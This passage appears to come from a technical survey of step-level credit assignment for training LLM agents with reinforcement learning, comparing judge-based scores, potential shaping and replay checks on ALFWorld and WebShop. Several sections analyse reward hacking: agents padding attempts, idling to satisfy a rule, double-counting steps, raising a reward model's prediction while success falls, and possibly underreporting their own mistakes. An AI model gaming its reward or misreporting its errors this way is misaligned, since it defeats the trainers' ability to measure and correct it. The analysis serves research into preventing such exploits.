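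GRPO gains the most, as expected, because it has no step scores of its own. The judge also supplies a signal when every attempt in a group fails, which happened in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups in the first round. In those nine ALFWorld groups, steps where the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the steps in the top tenth by credit.

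The judge is also cheap, at less than $20 per ALFWorld run, and scoring took under 2% of the training time. Liu and colleagues paid more, even though the attempts here could be longer. The cost is lower partly because one request can carry up to 24 questions about the same log. In separate tests of finding errors, JEV cost $0.06 to $0.73 per thousand tasks, compared with $10.70 to $27.20 for a general language model (Claude Sonnet 5).

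Accurate step scores can still train an agent badly, as happened on WebShop. The untrained agent mostly bought the wrong products, so JEV gave its purchases an average score of 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46. The low scores were fair, but Fan and colleagues at first compared every step with the average of all steps in the group, which made searching look good and buying look bad. In a pilot run, the number of attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds, although buying is the only way to succeed. They solved this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. The judge then ranks the choices within each kind of action, and the outcome reward determines how often the agent takes each kind.

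The claim that credit assignment has been "addressed" is close to fair for ALFWorld with a small policy, where a 94% success rate leaves little to gain. On WebShop, about a quarter of the tasks still fail, and the improvements over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of WebShop's evaluation goals also occur in training. On goals that don't, the scores raised GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0%, which is a smaller gain than in the table, and these results come from single runs.

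The gains are also uneven across tasks. Adding the scores to GiGPO lowered success on two-object tasks in familiar rooms from 81.1% to 67.8%, with large differences between runs. The evidence covers one judge, one policy size and two text environments, and each environment has its own question, weight and basis for comparison. This evidence supports the more modest title, though "general-purpose" is somewhat doubtful. A judge can replace labelled steps in these two environments, but someone still has to define progress in each.

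### Hindsight bias

A judge model that is given the outcome of an attempt may score a reasonable decision too low because it turned out badly, or a lucky one too high. It could misjudge the decision to open drawer A in this way.

The obvious remedy is to hide the ending from the judge. Liu and colleagues removed the success label, but the actions and observations usually still reveal the result. The prefix view hides the ending completely, but the judge then scores putting a cold mug in the cabinet (0.79) above going to the microwave (0.23).

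The question can also state the right standard. Under Fan and colleagues' wording, a visit to an unsearched place earns credit whether or not the agent finds anything there. In the first training round, JEV gave steps to new places an average of 0.48, returns to old ones 0.14 and looking around 0.09. On the cloth trajectory, it would therefore probably score opening drawer A well above looking at the shelf, although the removal test labelled opening the drawer redundant and looking at the shelf necessary.

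Policies trained with the judge's scores added to GRPO went to new places in 37.5% of their steps, compared with 14.0% for plain GRPO. They returned to old places in 24.2% of their steps, compared with 42.8% for plain GRPO.

Fan and colleagues' judge knows how each attempt ended, so they also checked whether its scores merely reflected the outcome. Over the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome explained 7%. Steps with no effect scored equally low in successes and failures. The judge was therefore not simply scoring steps by outcome. The result for steps with no effect is weaker evidence about the doubtful cases, because those steps are useless however the attempt ends. A better test would give the judge the same search with two different endings and compare the scores.

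Comparing each score with the group's average creates another problem. Early in training that average was about 0.15, so a visit that scored 0.48 earned credit. If a better policy raised the average to 0.6, the same visit would lose credit, and training would again discourage searches that found nothing.

If every search earned credit, an agent could keep earning it by browsing forever. The WebShop question therefore counts a search only if the agent then opened a product from the page it led to, deliberately judging the search by what the agent did next.

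### Steps that only look like progress

The cold mug in the cabinet scored well because it resembled the finished task. Hindsight only partly corrected this, lowering the score from 0.79 to 0.60. Reminding the model that requirements may depend on one another might not fix the rest. When Liu and colleagues gave their six models such a reminder while the models were acting, success changed by between −2.8 and +5.2 points.

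Breaking up the goal looks more promising. JEV found the right step far more often when placing was no longer part of the goal, so a trainer could ask about one requirement at a time, such as whether the action helped to heat the mug. But this result comes from choosing actions, and breaking up the goal may affect judging differently. BlueLM-GUI also splits the goal into a list of conditions, which improved training, but it used the list only to judge whole attempts, not individual steps.

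An agent can exploit a simple rule more easily than a judge. As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced JEV with a rule that scored an action 1 if it was valid, had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to look around, check what it was carrying and examine objects, all of which satisfy the rule. After 60 rounds it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with JEV's scores. With JEV, these idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%. The comparison used one run per method, but the differences are large.

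### Paying twice for the same step

In the mug attempt, JEV gave credit for both placings, scoring them 0.60 and 0.85. An agent trained on such scores could earn extra credit by putting an object down, picking it up and putting it down again. A judge that reads the whole log can catch simple repetition. JEV gave the second look around the room about 0.25 in every view, and Fan and colleagues' question includes an instruction to reject repeats. Undoing and redoing a useful step is harder to catch because each action, taken alone, changes something.

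Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, pay most of the credit only once. Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions for each type of task, covering useful information the agent might find, requirements it might meet and invalid actions it might take. No judge model runs during training. Each step is then worth:

step reward = 0.2 × (credit for every condition the step meets, minus penalties for invalid actions) + 0.8 × (credit for conditions met for the first time)

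Suppose washing the cloth meets a condition worth 0.25. The first washing scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Each repeat still scores 0.05, so five repeats would add as much as the first washing.

Removing the first-time credit hurt performance on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions more than removing the other part of the reward did. Using only the first-time credit lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%, though some of that loss may come from also dropping the penalties for invalid actions. With the mixed reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy did about as well as GraphGPO on ALFWorld (92.0% against 91.7%) and somewhat better on WebShop (78.4% against 75.5%).

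How well the remedy works depends on how the conditions are worded. If a condition is "the mug is in the cabinet", the agent gets the first-time credit for putting the cold mug there, and the correct placement of the heated mug at the end gets almost none. Changing the condition to "the heated mug is in the cabinet" gives the credit to the right step.

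## Combining contribution scores with the outcome reward

A contribution score is only an estimate, and an agent trained on nothing else will learn to raise the estimate whether or not it completes more tasks. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports an example on ALFWorld. Its method, which shares the name AgentPRM with Xi and colleagues' method, trains a reward model on 10,000 attempts to predict how well things turn out after each action. The policy then trains to raise that prediction without further reference to real outcomes. The success rate peaked at 82% and began to fall after 400 training steps, eventually reaching 70%, while the predicted reward on validation tasks kept rising.

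Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, looking for a warning sign that didn't require measuring success. All their scores rose together, so comparing them gave no warning. It did help to stop training in time, collect new attempts with the improved policy and retrain the reward model on them. Three such rounds raised the success rate from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%.

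Most trainers keep the outcome reward and combine the step scores with it. They can add a score to each step's advantage, average the scores into the reward for the whole attempt, subtract a penalty for redundant steps (as Wen and colleagues do in successful attempts), or give step rewards only when the task succeeds. The choice affects how much accurate scores can help training and how much wrong ones can distort it.

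### Adding a step score to the outcome advantage

The most direct combination is a sum:

step advantage = outcome advantage + weight × (step score − mean step score in the group)

Subtracting the mean, or centring, gives a step credit only if it scores above average. The table uses a weight of 0.5 and a group mean of 0.45. The three scores are roughly the averages from Liu and colleagues' judge, which labelled each action as helpful or not, given the whole attempt.

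| Action | Step score | In a success (+1) | In a failure (−1) | When all attempts share one outcome (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a subgoal, such as washing the cloth | 0.66 | +1.105 | −0.895 | +0.105 |
| Other | 0.44 | +0.995 | −1.005 | −0.005 |
| Has no effect, such as a second look at the shelf | 0.30 | +0.925 | −1.075 | −0.075 |

In a successful attempt, the useless action still gets 84% as much credit as the one that completed a subgoal, so training still strongly reinforces it. The correction has more effect over several attempts. If each action appears in one successful attempt and one failed attempt, the outcome advantages cancel, leaving the useless action with a total of 0.925 − 1.075 = −0.15 and the useful one with +0.21. This assumes that an action gets the same contribution score whether the attempt succeeds or fails, which Fan and colleagues found to be true of actions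 without effect.

A weight above 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, would give the useless action negative credit even in a successful attempt. At that weight, the useful action would also earn about +0.4 in a failed attempt, which is what a contribution score is meant to do. But the judge's score would then determine the sign of the credit in both cases, and the outcome reward could no longer outweigh a mistaken score.

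The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPRL, which trains a second model to prefer the better of two attempts, then scores each action by how much more probable that model makes it than the old policy did. OPRL uses a weight of 1, but first centres the scores and divides them by their standard deviation across the group. If that standard deviation were 0.15, this would be equivalent to a weight of 6.7 on the raw scores.

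The last column of the table applies to much of training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, found that 59% to 64% of the groups in their ALFWorld runs had only successes or only failures. That share reached about 75% by the end of training with GiGPO and with their own method, FAULT. In the FAULT run, the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded rose from 11.6% to 70.3%.

The outcomes in these groups don't differ, so the step score is the only signal, and the outcome reward can't correct a bad score. Training therefore depends increasingly on the step scores as the agent improves.

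### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add step rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pay the agent for changes in it:

extra reward for a step = γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before it)

Here γ is the discount factor that the task already uses. The potential can be any function of the state, even a poor guide to progress. Without a discount (γ = 1), the extra rewards in an attempt of T steps add up to:

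(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, just as the chances of success do in the before-and-after scores. They still cancel with a discount, because the first step contributes γΦ₁ and the second step's −Φ₁ becomes −γΦ₁ when its reward arrives one step later. If the trainer sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started, so no sequence of actions can increase it.

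Suppose the potential is 0 while the cloth is in the drawer, 0.5 when the agent holds it dirty, 0.8 when the agent holds it clean, and 0 once the attempt is over. Taking the cloth earns 0.5, washing it earns 0.3, and putting it on the shelf, which ends the attempt, earns −0.8, for a total of 0. An agent that takes the cloth, puts it back and takes it again earns 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, the same as taking it once.

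Some rewards for intermediate steps can lead an agent to go in circles. In a well-known case from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in loops and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs of this sort to rewards that aren't differences in potential. They also prove that any change to the original reward, other than rescaling it or adding a difference in potential, may make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

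The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Because every attempt from the same start gets the same extra total, shaping can't make the agent prefer the four-step success on the cloth task to the six-step one if both earn the same original reward. It can speed up learning by rewarding the washing as soon as it happens, but the agent can still look at the shelf on the way, as long as looking does no harm.

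The changes in the chance of success at each step nearly fit this form, except that the final value is the outcome R instead of 0. They add up to R − V₀, where V₀ is the chance of success at the start, so adding them to the outcome reward gives R + (R − V₀) = 2R − V₀. This counts the outcome twice but doesn't change how attempts rank.

A judge rates each action separately, so its scores don't necessarily cancel when the agent returns to an earlier state. In the mug attempt from the previous section, putting the cold mug in the cabinet and taking it out again leaves the agent where it was, so changes in potential would add up to 0 (ignoring the discount). The judge scores these actions 0.60 and 0.50, which leaves a total gain of 0.20 after subtracting a mean of 0.45 from each.

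Even scores that are true differences in potential can lose the guarantee in practice. The theorem applies when each action is credited with the total reward that follows from it. If a trainer rescales each step's score within a group and adds it only to that step's own advantage, later scores don't cancel it. Liu and colleagues argue that OPRL's learned scores are potential-based shaping because their total over an attempt matches the attempt's quality up to a constant. But OPRL normalizes the scores and then uses each one separately in training, so a proof about their total doesn't directly apply.

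### Averaging step scores into the final reward

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, averaged contribution scores into the reward for a task with no correct answer. Their agent, AI Night-Scientist, writes research proposals. It receives only the title of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation and takes up to five actions. It can search for papers, stage a debate between simulated researchers, challenge an assumption behind the proposal ("spark"), write a draft, or stop. For the first three, it also chooses a level of creativity. For example, a low-creativity search uses the proposal's own terms, while a high-creativity one looks in distant fields.

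The outcome reward comes from GPT-4.1, which compares the finished proposal with retrieved papers. It scores the novelty of the ideas relative to earlier work, the feasibility of the plan and the relevance of the proposal to the title. Novelty and relevance are averages over the proposal's ideas, but feasibility is the score of the least feasible part, since one impossible phase can make the whole project fail. The three scores count equally.

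In the version with step scores, the judge also rates every action before the final write on two scales from 1 to 5. Exploration measures how much new ground the action covered compared with earlier actions, and contribution measures how much it added to the finished proposal's novelty, feasibility and overall quality. The judge sees the earlier actions when it rates contribution, and it is instructed to give a low rating to an action that mostly repeats them. This is meant to stop a second, similar search from getting credit that belongs to the first.

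Software converts the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, so that a 3 becomes 0, and averages exploration and contribution for each action. Every action the agent could have taken but didn't counts as −1:

process reward = (sum of the action scores − number of unused slots) ÷ number of slots

The combined reward is half process reward and half outcome reward.

The −1 for unused slots is meant to discourage very short attempts, but it also rewards padding, because any action that scores above −1 raises the process reward more than leaving the slot empty. With five slots and two good actions that score 0.5 each, the process reward is (1 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.4. If the agent adds three weak actions that score −0.5 each, the reward rises by 0.3 to (1 − 1.5) ÷ 5 = −0.1. A score of −0.5 corresponds to a rating of 2, which on the exploration scale means that the action mostly overlaps with earlier ones.

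Dividing by the number of actions taken would remove this incentive, since the two good actions would score 0.5 and the padded attempt −0.1. But it would also create an incentive to stop early, because an agent whose first action scored 1 could only lower its average by continuing, even if the proposal needed more work.

Averaging also discards most of the information in the judge's step scores. GRPO turns the combined reward into one advantage for the whole attempt, so the scores affect which attempts training favours but not how credit is divided among their steps. If a single search shaped the proposal, that search gets the same credit as the unnecessary steps around it.

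Kargupta and colleagues compared the combined reward with the outcome reward alone for three 8-billion-parameter agents: AI Night-Scientist, an agent whose creativity levels change only the randomness of its writing, and a plain ReAct agent with the same actions but no creativity levels. For evaluation, GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible version of each project's original proposal from its records and related papers, to serve as a reference. The citation score is the percentage of comparisons in which a citation-prediction model ranked the agent's proposal above the reference. Originality is the percentage in which GPT-5.1 rated the agent's proposal as more original.

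| Agent | Citation score, outcome only → combined | Originality, outcome only → combined |
|---|---|---|
| AI Night-Scientist | 29.89 → 26.20 | 56.32 → 61.61 |
| Levels change only randomness | 11.52 → 10.35 | 19.82 → 13.33 |
| Plain ReAct | 24.94 → 2.10 | 46.60 → 6.54 |

The changes for AI Night-Scientist could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap on both measures. Its loss of variety is clearer because those intervals don't overlap. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over seven categories, the score for research approaches fell from 0.943 to 0.853 and the score for contribution types fell from 0.425 to 0.362. The agent also challenged assumptions more often, which fits a reward for exploration, although an agent that makes the same kind of move in every proposal explores less across proposals.

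The plain ReAct agent's collapse is harder to explain. Before any training, it scored 2.33 for citations and 6.54 for originality, and after training with the combined reward its scores were almost the same. It seems more likely that the training had little effect than that the agent learned to pad its attempts. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that rewarding the process helps only when the available actions offer clearly different ways to be creative. They also mention that their training could become unstable in long runs, which might explain some of the result.

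The comparison also does not show that contribution scores are harmful, because the combined reward introduced contribution, exploration and the penalty for unused slots at the same time. Training an agent with contribution scores alone, without the penalty for unused slots, would separate these effects.

### Tying step credit to success

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, prevent failed attempts from earning any positive step credit. Their method, Principle Process Reward, trains agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. A judge model with 8 billion parameters scores each search step from 0 to 1 against principles such as correctness and relevance. The reward is:

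step reward = step score + outcome − 1

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each step's reward is the sum of its score and the outcome, after subtracting an assumed average of ½ from each. A step that scores 0.8 earns +0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong, while a step that scores 0.3 earns +0.3 or −0.7. Better steps still earn more than worse ones within any attempt, but an agent can't make up for wrong answers by earning high scores for its searches.

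Xu and colleagues tested other ways to use the same judge with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over three sets of general-knowledge questions. The first row comes from their separate comparison with Search-R1, a method that rewards only the final answer.

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (Search-R1) | 42.9% |
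| Raw step scores plus outcome | 38.4% |
| Step scores rescaled to match the size of the outcome reward | 43.6% |
| Step scores summed into the final reward | 44.6% |
| Step score + outcome − 1 | 49.1% |

Adding raw step scores gave worse results than using the outcome reward alone, and two of the three adjustments barely improved on that baseline. The judge was right on only 61.3% of about 2,000 search steps labeled for correctness, compared with 59.0% for the general model from which Xu and colleagues built it. The gain from the formula therefore doesn't seem to require a very accurate judge, but it does require one that reliably returns a score. Two general models that Xu and colleagues tried as judges often failed to produce a score in the right format, which can give the agent persistently low rewards that its steps don't warrant.

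The formula can also reward padding, especially when the agent usually succeeds. If an extra step doesn't affect the answer, its expected reward is its score minus the agent's chance of failure. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time gains from such a step only if the step scores above 0.6. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the step only has to score above 0.1, which nearly any harmless search will do. Xu and colleagues' agent didn't learn to pad. During training it first searched more and then settled on one valid search per question, but it was still wrong about half the time.

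*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cancels the step reward after a failure instead of subtracting from it. Its agent finds tools in a library of about 50,000 and can call several at once. Before calling any, it writes a plan that lists the tools it has found, the dependencies between calls, and the order in which to run them. One part of the reward compares the plan with a map of how the tools depend on one another and checks whether the agent followed the plan.

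The obvious loophole is that the agent sets its own test. A plan can be consistent, and the agent can follow it exactly, even though it omits a tool that the task requires. Yue and colleagues close this loophole with a gate:

plan reward = average plan score × score of the final answer (from 0 to 1)

On ToolBench, a test of tool use, the agent completed 49.66% of tasks with the gate and 40.56% without it, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the reward. When Yue and colleagues removed the plan reward altogether, the agent completed 44.56%, so on this benchmark the plan reward helped with the gate but hurt without it. On a second benchmark, API-Bank, the three versions scored 24%, 20% and 18%, but it has only 50 tasks, so the scores differ by just one to three tasks.

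Gating withholds credit from good steps in failed attempts. In the fourth cloth attempt, where the agent washed the cloth and then put it back in the drawer, a gated step reward would give no credit for the washing. If every attempt in a group fails completely, all the plan rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing about planning from that group. In a mixed group, a failed attempt's plan reward of 0 is below the group's average, so training penalizes a sound plan twice, once through the outcome and once through the gated reward. Gating is still suitable for scores that an agent can easily inflate.

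ParaAgent also normalizes each kind of reward separately before adding them, so that a reward with a large spread doesn't dominate the others. When Yue and colleagues summed the same rewards first and then normalized the total, ToolBench success was 47.02%. That agent called more of the reference tools than ParaAgent but completed fewer tasks, which suggests that part of the reward had begun to conflict with completing the task.

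### Shrinking unreliable scores

A trainer can also adjust the weight of each score according to how much evidence supports it. *AdaStep* does this for GiGPO's same-state comparisons. It keeps the outcome advantage unchanged and multiplies GiGPO's step score by a weight w, calculated separately for each state:

w = variance between the actions' average results ÷ total variance of the results

The weight is near 1 if the choice of action explains most of the difference in results, and near 0 if attempts that took the same action ended very differently. Suppose eight attempts reach the point where the agent holds a dirty cloth. In four, the agent washes the cloth, and three of those succeed. In the other four, it puts the cloth on the shelf dirty, and one succeeds because the agent notices the mistake. The average results are 0.75 and 0.25, each 0.25 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance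 between actions is 0.25² = 0.0625. With four successes and four failures, the total variance is 0.25. The weight is therefore 0.0625 ÷ 0.25 = 0.25, which reduces GiGPO's score for each action to a quarter of its usual value.

In the pot example from the first section, GiGPO's advantages for the pointless washing step added up to about +1.9. *AdaStep* gives that step +0.86 in the lucky success and −0.56 in each of the three failures, a total of about −0.8, so training discourages it.

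The method can also keep a correct action from being penalized for what the agent did afterward. In two attempts at a WebShop task, the agent clicked the right flavour of meat snack on the same page. In one attempt it finished the purchase in 8 steps, while in the other it went back to the search results, browsed more pages and took 23. Because GiGPO discounts later rewards, it gave the click +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. *AdaStep* gave it +1.07 and +0.35.

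With a 7-billion-parameter model, *AdaStep* raised success from GiGPO's 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld tasks of familiar kinds, and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. Calculating the credit took only about 1% longer. *AdaStep* also beat every fixed weight in the comparison, so the gain doesn't come merely from lowering a weight that was too high. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the WebShop gain was only 0.7 points, less than the variation between training runs.

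Calculating the weight requires at least two different actions from the same state and at least two results for each action. When either is missing, *AdaStep* gives the step score full weight. Only one of the four cloth attempts opened drawer A, so that action would keep the undeserved +0.50 that GiGPO gave it. This default worked better than the alternatives, though it seems backward to give the most weight to the scores with the least evidence. Ignoring the step score in such cases lowered success from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop.

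### Capping the penalty for mistakes

FAULT limits how much the step scores can subtract. After each attempt, the policy reviews the record and the outcome and lists its mistakes. For each mistake, it must name the type and the step, and quote the text that shows it. Software rejects any claim whose quotation doesn't appear in that step. A regression then sets a penalty for each type of mistake by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The types most strongly associated with failure get the largest penalties, and types that aren't associated with failure get none.

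total penalty = strength × sum over types of (price × mistakes of that type per step)

FAULT divides the penalty among the steps that contain mistakes, in proportion to the weight of each step's mistakes. The total penalty is always smaller than the difference between the rewards for success and failure, so every step in a successful attempt scores higher than any step in a failed one.

In the six-step cloth success, suppose the policy cites only the look at the shelf, the price is 1 and the strength is 0.6. The penalty is 0.6 × ⅙ = 0.1, so this step scores 0.9 and the other five score 1. FAULT then subtracts the average over all steps in the group. Assuming that it finds no other mistakes, the results are:

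| Group | The look at the shelf | Other steps in the same attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The four cloth attempts, two of which fail | +0.35 | +0.45 |
| The six-step success and three four-step successes | −0.094 | +0.006 |

Training still reinforces the look at the shelf in the mixed group, though a little less than the other steps, but discourages it in the group where every attempt succeeds. This example leaves out FAULT's comparison of steps taken in similar situations, which GiGPO also makes. Zhu and colleagues found a usable difference in credit in 95% of FAULT's groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. FAULT penalized at least one step in about 62% of successful attempts.

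With a 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT completed 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms. GiGPO reached 80.6% and GRPO 71.6% from the same starting model, which had already learned to diagnose its mistakes. On search questions, where attempts last at most four steps, FAULT's accuracy was 43.8%, below GiGPO's 46.5% and GRPO's 45.7%. In such short attempts, the outcome reward comes soon after the mistake, so step scores help less.

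A policy scored on the mistakes it reports can raise its score by reporting fewer. Zhu and colleagues remove this direct incentive by never training the model on the diagnoses it writes during reinforcement learning. Training could still have worsened the diagnoses indirectly, because the same weights produce both the diagnoses and the actions, but the share of errors found by a stronger model that the policy also reported rose from 66% to 71% during training.

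Zhu and colleagues used mistakes per step so that attempts wouldn't earn more just for being short. This creates another possible loophole, because an agent could halve its penalty by doubling the length of an attempt with harmless steps. The agent didn't do this in practice. FAULT's attempts averaged 12.0 steps near the end of training, compared with about 22 for GRPO's. Wasted steps also count as mistakes, and repeated visits to places the agent had already searched became rarer.

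There is little evidence that the cap helps. A version with no cap, and with penalty amounts fixed at the start of training, still completed 89.6% of tasks. Two other changes lowered success more. FAULT normally starts with a weak penalty, strengthens it and then gradually reduces it to zero. Keeping the overall strength constant lowered success to 79.1%. An earlier design that applied the penalty to every step of the attempt, instead of only the steps with mistakes, reached 77.6%. These versions also differed in other ways, so the drops can't be attributed to any one change.

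## Checking whether the scores are right

An agent can improve even when its step scores are wrong. In the RECAP experiments, shuffled credits shortened solutions as much as correctly placed ones did. In *SPA-RL*, a bonus for any command that worked helped as much as the learned step scores. A rise in success therefore doesn't show that the scores measure contribution, so they need separate checks. The table lists five, ordered from least to most work.

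| Check | What it needs | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the outcome | Finished attempts | The score separates successes from failures |
| Ranking within an attempt | Attempts with some steps labelled useful or useless | The score separates steps that share an outcome |
| Agreement with replay | An environment that can return to an earlier state | The score follows the measured effect of each action |
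| Choosing where to retry | Replay and a set of failed attempts | Restarting at the chosen step rescues more attempts than restarting elsewhere |
| Gain in training | Several full training runs | The agent learns more with the scores than without them |

### Why predicting success is not enough

The easiest check is to correlate the scores with the outcome. In the group of four cloth attempts, GRPO's own advantage has a correlation of exactly 1, even though it gives every step of an attempt the same score. Any score that mostly reflects how an attempt ended will also do well on this check.

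A simple correction is to subtract each attempt's average score from the score of each of its steps before comparing anything. GRPO's advantages then all become 0. A judge that sees the whole attempt and estimates whether the task will succeed also loses most of its signal, because its scores barely vary within an attempt.

Liu and colleagues also checked directly how well the judge ranked actions. For an attempt with four actions that completed a subgoal, for example, they counted how many of those actions were among the four the judge scored highest. The judge found 8 to 16 percentage points more of these actions when asked whether each action helped than when asked about success, at every number of such actions from two to eight. The question that led to better rankings also led to a better policy after training, so they recommend testing judges on recorded attempts before starting a training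 run, though their evidence comes from a single judge.

A ranking check needs a baseline that uses no information about the task. The obvious one uses each step's number as its score, so later steps score higher. In the six-step cloth trajectory, the solution needed steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 but not steps 1 and 4, which makes eight pairs of a useful step and a useless one. The baseline scores the useful step higher in six of them. A new scoring method that gets 75% of such pairs right may therefore reflect only the fact that successful attempts end with useful steps.

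This shortcut becomes visible in attempts where the agent loses progress. In the fourth cloth attempt, the step-number rule gives its highest score to putting the cloth back in the drawer, the step that ruins the attempt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports the same problem in robotics, where most of the evaluated models that score a robot's progress follow elapsed time rather than the state of the task when the two diverge. It recommends testing these models on movements that have no effect and on cases where the robot makes progress and then loses it.

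### Replaying the same steps twice

Replay results are a better check on a score than hand-made labels, but they are noisy. The October 2026 version of *Credit Without Ground Truth*, by Haiyue Zhang, measured this noise using 43 ALFWorld attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model, with four steps spread over each attempt. At each of these 172 steps, the model continued 16 times from the recorded action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. A step's replay result is the success rate after the recorded action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

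Haiyue Zhang then repeated all of this with new random seeds, for a total of 43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations. This took about 28 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Both sets measure the same steps, actions and policy, so any disagreement between them is noise.

How well they agree depends on the measure. Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, and large values have the most influence on it. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then compares the ranks. Both run from −1 to 1. In this invented example, two sets of replays measure the same five steps:

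| Step | Result in the first set | Result in the second set | Rank in the first set | Rank in the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 5 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.996, because both sets show one large effect and four tiny ones. For Spearman, the ranks differ by 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3. The squares add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 20 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0. The same step ranks first in both sets, but the other four are in reverse order.

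The real sets show a milder version of this. The table compares the second set, at its full 16 continuations per action, with smaller and larger parts of the first:

| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

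More continuations made the estimated sizes of the steps' effects much more reliable but hardly improved their order, probably because most effects are near zero and their order is mostly chance. Even with 16 continuations per action, only 3 of the 172 results in the second set were clearly different from zero.

The order was more reliable within single attempts. Of the 258 pairs of steps from the same attempt, 150 had no tie in either set, and the two sets agreed on the order of 103 of those 150. The median Spearman correlation within an attempt was 0.600 across the 29 of 43 attempts for which it could be calculated. In the other 14, all four steps had the same result in at least one set.

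These figures limit how closely any score can match replay. If the two sets have independent errors of equal size, even a score equal to the true contributions would have a Pearson correlation of only about √0.736 ≈ 0.86 with either set. When a score disagrees with replay, either may therefore be wrong.

### How two scores compared with replay

Haiyue Zhang tested two scores against an earlier set of replays, which covered far more steps (1,768) but had only three continuations per action. The first score came from a 72-billion-parameter judge that rated each step −1, 0 or 1. The second was a hindsight-probability score adapted from HCAPO. For each score, Zhang calculated the Spearman correlation with the replay results within each attempt, then took the median over attempts.

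| Score | Median correlation | 95% interval | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 32 |
| Hindsight probability | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 37 |

To see whether chance could explain these medians, Haiyue Zhang shuffled each attempt's scores among its steps 10,000 times. Shuffled judge scores almost never did as well as the real ones (p = 0.0024), while shuffled hindsight scores often did (p = 0.31). The judge's ratings therefore contain some information about the order of the steps, though not much. Some of it may come from the kind of action or how late it occurs, which the shuffling doesn't rule out. The test didn't establish any alignment for the hindsight score, but it didn't rule it out either.

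The replays used here also ranked the steps poorly. On the 172 steps that Haiyue Zhang measured again, the results from three continuations had a Spearman correlation of only 0.063 with those from the larger second set. Using 16 continuations per action on those steps didn't settle how well the judge does. Only 13 attempts varied enough to include, and their median was 0.775, with an interval from 0 to 0.775. The same 13 attempts also had a median of 0.775 with three continuations, so the increase from 0.114 comes from the different sample, not the extra continuations.

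The hindsight score was highest relative to the replay results on actions that the policy was already likely to take, with a median rank correlation of 0.752. Some of this correlation is expected, because the score is calculated from the action's probability. It suggests using the policy's own confidence in each action as another baseline for scores of this kind.

Haiyue Zhang posted an abstract in August 2026 stating that none of the signals tested was better than chance at identifying which steps mattered. The October version is more qualified, partly because it uses a different test. The older test compared each real correlation with one from a single random shuffle, and by that standard neither score shows a clear advantage even now. In simulated data with a three-level score like the judge's and a true correlation of about 0.4, the newer test detected the correlation 90% of the time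 and the older one only 56%.

The August abstract also reported that 30.5% of steps had a measurable effect. The October version shows that this figure provides little information about the steps. Each result compared the success rate of three runs using the recorded action with that of twelve runs using alternatives. If just one of the 15 runs succeeds, the difference between the two rates must be either ⅓ or −1/12. In 509 of the 540 nonzero results, the number of successes made a difference of zero impossible in this way. If the successes had landed at random among the recorded actions and the alternatives, about 537 steps would still have shown a nonzero difference.

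A score of zero is no more conclusive. At 1,184 steps, all 15 runs failed, but an action that succeeds 37% of the time has a one-in-four chance of failing three times in a row.

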